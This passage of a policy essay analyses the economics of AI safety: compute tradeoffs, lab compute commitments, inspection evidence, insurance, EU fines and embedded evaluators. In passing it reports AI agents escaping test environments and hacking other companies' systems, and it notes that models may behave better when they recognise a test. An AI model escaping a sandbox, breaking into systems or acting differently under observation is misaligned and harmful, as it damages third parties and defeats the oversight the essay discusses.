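| Full speed, with 5% for safety throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% for safety throughout, paid for by customers | 58% |
| The same loss to customers, with most of the safety work done early | 51% |
| The best rule tested that can also cut capability research | 50% to 51% |

Under the third rule, safety's share of all compute starts at more than a third and falls back to 5% by the halfway point. Safety work is most worthwhile early because what researchers learn protects the rest of the period, and because customers give up less when models are weaker and there are fewer chips.

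The fall from 75% to 51% depends on several strong assumptions.

- The starting risk is 75%. If it were 25%, the same method would cut it to 14%.
- Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Half of what the lab learns about safety at full speed needs no dedicated compute.
- The danger ends when the period ends. In a version where it continues, giving safety a constant 14.8% leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%.
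- The regulator can see how the lab uses every chip and can enforce the split.
- A rival appears only as a limit of 12 months on any delay, and compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does.

The threshold is also easy to move. If a lab already puts more than 64% of its compute into capability research, each further chip adds so little speed that research is the better place to take safety compute from in every case. Gan notes that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026, and concludes that its extra safety compute should come from research. But the other 73% includes people who use Claude for free. Tom's Hardware subtracts its estimate for them and gets at least 66%, just above the threshold, and that still includes Claude's everyday work for Anthropic's own staff. A different assumption about how quickly extra service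 loses its value can also reverse the answer.

The lab in Gan's model has no interest in profit, so the model can't predict what a company would choose. His reading of the prospectus is more useful for a diagnosis. He reads it as showing that Anthropic could sell more computing power but keeps the chips for research. It must therefore value an hour of research on those chips above the revenue from selling that hour. A safety team at such a company has to do work worth more than the use in the last row of the table of chip-hours, and comparing its work with lost sales would understate what the company gives up.

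### Bills that arrive whether or not a model does

Developers order compute long before they need it. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of it for compute. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

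Anthropic owes much of the money even if it doesn't use the chips. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $121.3 billion promised to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft on those terms. If Anthropic spends less than it promised Amazon by April 2036, it must pay the difference, and Mint's *Explained* adds that it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract. An earlier draft of the prospectus put total commitments at $518 billion over a decade. Reuters, as cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, found that about 80% of that was either impossible to cancel or owed regardless of use.

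SpaceX's AI business supplies Anthropic with chips but also competes with it by developing the Grok models. The Hindustan Times quotes the prospectus on their deal, which is worth up to $120.5 billion and under which Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. If Anthropic slowed down by using fewer of these chips, it would still be paying a rival for them. If it found a way to hand them back, the rival could use them to train Grok.

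These contracts make a delay more expensive in one fairly small way. Anthropic spends about 15 cents of every dollar of revenue on serving customers. If it rented its chips by the hour, and a delay cost it $1 billion in sales, it could save up to $150 million by renting fewer chips. Under a contract it must pay in full, it would save nothing unless it found another use for the chips.

The larger effect is on how long a delay the company can survive. The $70.7 billion due within a year is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Its revenue is growing very fast, but Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time while its own commitments remain. The obligations therefore work much like debt, which was associated with more injuries in the workplace studies. The cash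 and short-term investments Anthropic held in June would cover the $70.7 billion almost twice, so it could easily afford a six-week delay in 2026. A six-month delay after its growth had slowed would be a much greater risk.

If demand is lower than expected, however, the same contracts leave the company with chips it has paid for but can't fully use. Safety work then costs almost nothing extra, as in the first row of the table of chip-hours. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its capacity around a pessimistic forecast, near the bottom tenth of possible outcomes, so that it can always pay its bills. This is prudent, but a company that ordered only enough for that forecast would be short of chips about nine times out of ten. Safety teams would then usually be asking for compute that somebody else wanted. They would do better to ask for it a year or more earlier, when the company is deciding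 how much to order.

### Whether more compute makes safety cheaper

OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a test that took up 10% of its chips would take up only 0.6% two years later, if the test stayed the same. Stronger models need harder tests, so the actual drop is smaller. The work displaced by each chip-hour of testing also becomes less valuable only if the company starts to run out of valuable uses for its chips, and Anthropic's experience suggests that growth alone doesn't cause this.

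*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects safety when similar developers compete. It finds that more expensive compute makes developers safer only if extra resources improve performance faster than they improve safety. Cheaper compute therefore helps safety if testing and monitoring benefit from scale at least as much as the models do. A method for using compute directly to improve safeguards could matter more than the price of compute.

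AI that does research may be such a method. Only a few hundred people may work on AI safety, and they are hard to hire, but a company with enough chips can run thousands of agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on one benchmark for reproducing results, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to the benchmark's ceiling 15 months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on a task for at least 16 hours. Agents like this could write tests or search old transcripts for break-ins.

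Whether AI agents are cheaper than people depends on what else the chips could do. Suppose agents can do the work of a safety researcher who costs $1.3 million a year, using chips that rent for $400,000 a year. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, the work adds no cost. If they would otherwise earn three times their rent from customers, the company gives up $1.2 million in revenue and saves only $100,000 by using agents.

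Faster work also doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress, and the AI Futures Project's model suggests about eight times. This is probably because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. If safety research works the same way, a hundred AI agents could design a hundred tests in an afternoon, but those tests would still have to wait for compute, in competition with experiments designed by the capability teams' own agents.

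## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

A remedy that addresses the wrong cause can leave a company no safer. Giving a safety team more chips will produce more testing if the team lacked chips, but not if managers cut tests short whenever a rival is about to launch. Fining a company that doesn't know how to monitor its AI agents may mainly discourage it from disclosing what they do.

The table assumes that an observer has confirmed that the company neglects the practice and has found the likely cause.

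| Cause | Remedy | Sign that it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff don't know how to do it | Shared methods, and people who have used them before | Teams start testing once they have help, with no change in pay | The practice lapses when the expert leaves |
| The people who would do the work lose by it | Changes to pay, budgets or authority | Testers keep their full four weeks when engineers deliver a model late | Staff meet the new target and neglect whatever it leaves out |
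| The losses fall on outsiders | Liability, insurance or fines | The company pays for safeguards that its customers never notice | It hides evidence, or the harm exceeds what it can pay |
| Rivals would gain from its caution | A common rule | Testing time no longer shrinks when a rival is about to launch | Some developers stay outside the rule or choose lenient auditors |
| The practice costs more than it is worth to everyone together | Research into a cheaper method | Companies adopt it as the price falls | Each company waits for another to pay for the research |

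If the evidence doesn't settle the cause, it makes sense to start with shared methods, which need no new law and don't put bonuses at risk, though someone still has to pay to develop them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies do too little safety research because the upfront cost is high and rivals can copy the results. In other industries, outsiders have sometimes funded such research. American car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the government's road-safety agency did.

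Changing pay, budgets or authority is harder, because the executives who must agree to it may have priorities that caused the problem. Outsiders who can't change a company's bonus scheme can still make it more expensive for the company to neglect safety.

### What inspections did in California

The Californian study of random inspections provides some of the best evidence on whether outside pressure makes firms safer, and at what cost. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) covers inspections of single-site firms from 1996 to 2006. It matches each of the 409 inspected firms with the firm closest in size in the same industry and region.

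They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, not from the logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order firms to fill them, so an inspection can make injuries appear to rise.

| Outcome | Effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −9.4% | Excludes zero |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | Excludes zero |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
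| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. That difference is about five firms and could easily be due to chance. The drop in injuries lasted at least five years. The sales estimate is much less precise and doesn't rule out a loss of 8%.

Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, calculated that an inspection saved a firm and its insurer about $33,000 in compensation costs over five years. He put the total at $98,000 to $197,000 after adding indirect costs such as lost production, but those figures rely on a survey of executives' own estimates of indirect costs. The researchers also didn't measure what firms spent fixing the problems inspectors found, so the net saving is unclear.

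Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but the US Department of Labor's review rated its causal evidence as only moderate. The regulator chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose from, so they had to assemble the comparison group themselves.

The same researchers later studied federal inspections, which the government had assigned by lottery among 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that workplaces picked for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would still appear about 7% of the time. The study again found no detectable effect on sales, employment or survival. Inspectors eventually visited about a quarter of the workplaces that were not picked,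 which would reduce the measured benefit. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each federal inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. They also found that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026) report a larger figure in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections*, which covers research from Europe and North America. They pooled earlier results and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. Few of the studies they reviewed were randomised, though, so a reduction of 3% to 10% is a safer expectation.

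### Inspecting for disasters that have never happened

These results transfer best to AI failures that are common and easy to recognise, such as customers' agents obeying hidden instructions from attackers. An inspector in a California factory could see that a machine had no guard, and decades of injuries had shown why it needed one. Few AI rules are based on such a long record. The factories were also small, averaging 34 employees, and many probably had no safety specialist. A leading AI developer, by contrast, may know far more about its own systems than an inspector does.

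Nobody could repeat the study for rare disasters, because a few years without a disaster would be likely with or without inspections. Those years would be as weak a test of an inspector's effectiveness as they are of a safety team's.

Inspectors could count near misses instead. KTVU lists cases disclosed between July and September 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google hacked into other organisations' systems. A fall in such break-ins under inspection would be encouraging, but the risk of a disaster could still rise if it had different causes. In the study of coal mines, listed companies mainly broke the rules meant to prevent unlikely accidents. An inspector of AI companies should therefore check safeguards against unlikely accidents directly, even where near misses are falling.

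### When insurers make firms safer

Insurance gives the insurer a reason to prevent a developer's accidents, but it weakens the developer's own reason to prevent them, which economists call moral hazard. The firm in the earlier example spent $10 million to halve an expected loss of $40 million. If an insurer had covered the entire loss for a fixed premium, the firm would have gained nothing by spending that money. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for the developer's reduced effort.

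Insurers can leave part of each loss with the customer, charge careful customers less, inspect them, or refuse to cover anyone who lacks certain safeguards. According to Trout, insurers put the most effort into these measures when they have a few large customers and could face enormous claims, because they can't afford to learn from a series of disasters. He expects less benefit from insuring against ordinary product faults, since a company already loses customers over those.

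Clear, strict liability also helps. An insurer can save money either by preventing harm or by making the harm harder to prove in court. Trout cites research which found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damning information about their customers' security. If a developer had to pay for harm whether or not it had been careless, it would gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

Harm that appears slowly is difficult to insure. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, too late for higher premiums to prevent their exposure. By then, some of the companies responsible no longer existed. Harm from AI could be similarly delayed if, for example, a model wrote flawed code that attackers first exploited years later.

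### What a premium can and can't do

Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion, which limits how much a premium discount can encourage safety. In the earlier example, a $50 million practice would halve a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of disaster. A premium equal to the expected payout would be $2 million a year, so the practice would save the developer only $1 million a year. For the discount alone to justify the practice, the yearly chance of a $20 billion claim would have to be at least 1 in 200.

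A fair insurance premium also adds no incentive for a $400 billion developer that already takes the risk seriously, because it replaces a loss the developer would have borne anyway. It matters more for a $1 billion start-up, which would otherwise ignore any harm above that amount (the judgment-proof problem).

Large companies don't always take the risk of causing a disaster seriously. Trout finds little evidence that the major developers are too poor to pay for the harm they might do. He worries more about competition, overconfident founders and managers who expect to have moved on before a disaster happens. An insurance premium can help with these problems because managers have to pay it every year, even if they think a disaster is impossible.

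To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate the risk. Most estimates come from past claims, and advanced AI has hardly any large ones. Insurers have worked around a lack of claims before by modelling the physics of hurricanes or the possible targets of terrorists. Trout concludes that they can usually price a danger they have identified but struggle with one that nobody has thought of. The break-ins of 2026 give them a few cases, though the damage was too small to show what a much worse incident would cost.

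Insurers have mostly avoided the problem so far. Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover everyday failures such as false answers, but those policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure.

### The nuclear industry's mutual insurer

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. An insurance company already covered American nuclear operators for harm to the public, and Trout thinks the insurer made a real effort to monitor them, but that didn't prevent the accident.

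The accident turned the public against the whole industry, and operators realised that each depended on the others to be careful. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. An operator must belong to the institute to buy the insurer's policies, and a bad inspection can raise its premium. Like Askell and colleagues, Trout thinks self-regulation has worked well here partly because a government regulator backs it up. When one company resisted, the institute passed damaging information to the regulator, and the company's chief executive lost his job.

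A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have more at stake than the $20 billion it could pay out, because a disaster at one member would damage the others' reputations. Trout proposes that the law require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, and forbid them to use an insurer owned by a single developer. The mutual could then make a safeguard a condition of cover, which would be a stronger incentive than a $1 million discount if the developer can't operate without cover.

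Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, although he says it did not fund the research. His plan would also give a monopoly to one insurer, run by the companies it is supposed to restrain. Nuclear operators already had to share the cost of one another's largest accidents before 1979, but they built an effective system only after one of them had a major accident. AI developers may also need a major accident to prompt them, and theirs could be much more harmful.

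### When a European fine makes obeying pay

A fine gives a company a financial reason to obey if complying costs less than the fine, F, multiplied by the chance, q, that the company will have to pay it. If compliance costs c, obeying pays when

c < q × F.

The European Union's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The table shows the most that two hypothetical companies should spend on complying if they expect the maximum fine for breaking the rules and see no other benefit in following them.

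| Chance of being fined | Company with turnover of €200 million | Company with turnover of €50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €0.15 million | €15 million |
| 5% | €0.75 million | €75 million |
| 25% | €3.75 million | €375 million |
| 100% | €15 million | €1.5 billion |

The larger company should adopt a €50 million practice if neglecting it carries more than a 3.3% chance of the maximum fine. The smaller company would save money by skipping the practice and paying the fine, even if it were certain to be caught. Neither company would delay a launch just to avoid a fine if the delay cost €2 billion.

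Companies may expect to pay less than the maximum. If the larger company expected a fine of €300 million, the chance of being fined would have to be about 17% before the €50 million practice saved money. The 3% is also calculated on the previous financial year's turnover, which favours companies that grow quickly. If the larger company's turnover had quadrupled since then, its maximum fine would be only €375 million.

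The European Commission's more powerful threat is to restrict a model's access to the European market. If the larger company made a fifth of its sales there, three months of exclusion would cost it €2.5 billion in revenue.

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after agents from both companies had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such testing as research. Companies can only guess at q until the Commission decides its first cases.

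Detection may be the weakest part of a system of fines. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and KTVU reports that Google disclosed this in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. A regulator could deter the larger company more by raising the chance of a maximum fine from 5% to 25% than by doubling the fine. But a company that expects fines has a reason to keep outsiders away from its records, so a regulator that relies on fines needs a right to inspect.

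### Visible measures and useful ones

Even a company that responds to pressure may choose the wrong safety measures. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes two ways a developer might choose. A developer that wants to reduce danger, but is perhaps rushed by a competitor, picks the measures that add the most safety for what it gives up. One that acts because of pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff picks whatever will satisfy them while giving up as little as possible.

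Suppose a company has $20 million to spend. It could monitor all of its internal agents and prevent six break-ins a year, or publish detailed safety reports and prevent one. A company that mainly wants to prevent break-ins would choose the monitoring, but one more concerned with its critics may prefer the reports, because critics can read them but can't see the monitoring.

The difference affects which remedies work. If researchers halved the cost of monitoring, the first developer would probably do more of it, but the second might not change at all. Calls for "more spending on safety" could produce only more reports. Redwood Research concludes that people who want to influence a developer of the second kind should often demand a particular measure, and weigh both how much good it would do and how easily outsiders can understand and check it.

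A measure that outsiders can check is sometimes the better choice, because an insincere company could do a bad job of any other kind without being noticed. Redwood Research gives this as one reason to favour methods for controlling models that might misbehave. Outsiders can test these methods more reliably than they can judge whether a company has given its model good values.

Employees are in a better position than outsiders to bargain with the company because they can choose useful measures and see whether it carries them out. But they too can press for the wrong things if they haven't studied the problem.

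Companies can also satisfy a law with a document written for that purpose. thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic was the first developer to write a separate, weaker safety framework for legal compliance, and that this framework has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. This suggests that a regulator who reads only the legal document may learn little about the company's real practice. It doesn't show that Anthropic became less careful, because the company still has its main policy.

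An observer can tell the two kinds of developer apart by checking whether each takes useful measures that bring no publicity, such as finishing external tests before staff use a model widely. A company that neglects such measures but publishes long reports is probably responding to its audience.

### Evaluators inside the company

The permanent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could reveal some of a company's hidden practices. Amodei, who wants every frontier developer to have them, compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. They would check whether the company followed its own rules "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

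Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what ordinary testing misses. Outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using it for months, when some of the worst accidents could happen. The break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final model could not have caught it. Danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't examine by testing the model alone. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Apollo Research stands to gain from the idea because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute.

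Companies have so far granted narrower access than "employee-like" suggests. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has the lowest and needs approval to publish. thezvi considers the arrangement valuable but thinks it falls short of what the companies promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

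The small number of evaluators is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. METR has about one evaluator for every 880 Anthropic employees, so the company's staff can write documents much faster than the evaluators can read them.

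Evaluators may also become too friendly with the company, a problem known as capture. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and those who are too critical could lose access and perhaps future work. Evaluators would have less to fear if a regulator assigned them and paid them from a common fund, but they might still grow close to people they work beside every day. The banking precedent is not wholly reassuring, since examiners worked inside large American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it.

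Observers can judge the arrangement by whether an evaluator keeps its access after publicly disagreeing with the firm. If METR disputes a redaction in public and still has access a year later, other evaluators will have a reason to speak freely.

### Mandatory testing

Evaluators can report a dangerous model but have no power to stop its release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that the American government should have that power, much as its aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute to an independent tester, who would check for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. In November he added limits on how quickly AI may improve itself, so the plan would set a common rule on speed as well as testing.

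A testing requirement that applied to every developer would directly address pressure from rivals. It would also make testing matter to executives who care only about the launch date. thezvi supports the idea but notes that the major developers already test their models, so a new law would add little unless a bad result had consequences. Redwood Research has a related worry about rules that cap risk. It expects the real risk to be far above anything a government would knowingly allow, so companies would pass only because the assessments were wrong.

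Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, so rules can be burdensome and ineffective. He would limit the government's role to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Without these protections, officials who can block a model could threaten to do so to punish a company for refusing them something else.

But strong protections can also make the government's power to block a model useless. In the list that thezvi reproduces, Calvin complains that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have made it extremely hard for the government to do so, and would have overridden significant parts of state law. In his November essay, however, Amodei opposed most federal limits on what states may do.

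Such a law may not come soon. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies".

### The cost to new companies

Established American developers could gain an advantage over newcomers at home too, because evaluation costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Anthropic expects its work with Accenture to cost at least $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A smaller company would have less to examine, but even a programme costing a tenth as much would take 4% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $500 million.

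A threshold based on compute exempts most start-ups, because they never train a frontier model. It would still apply to the few that might challenge the leaders, possibly before they had any revenue, since they would be training their first large model with investors' money. Raising the threshold for newcomers would be a mistake, because a model's danger doesn't depend on whether its developer has customers. The government could instead charge every developer in proportion to its revenue and use the money to pay for all the tests.

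This would leave the problem of delay. If established developers had booked most of the licensed testers, a newcomer might wait months with a finished model and no income. The law could require testers to start within 30 days of a request, as long as it also gave them enough time to finish.
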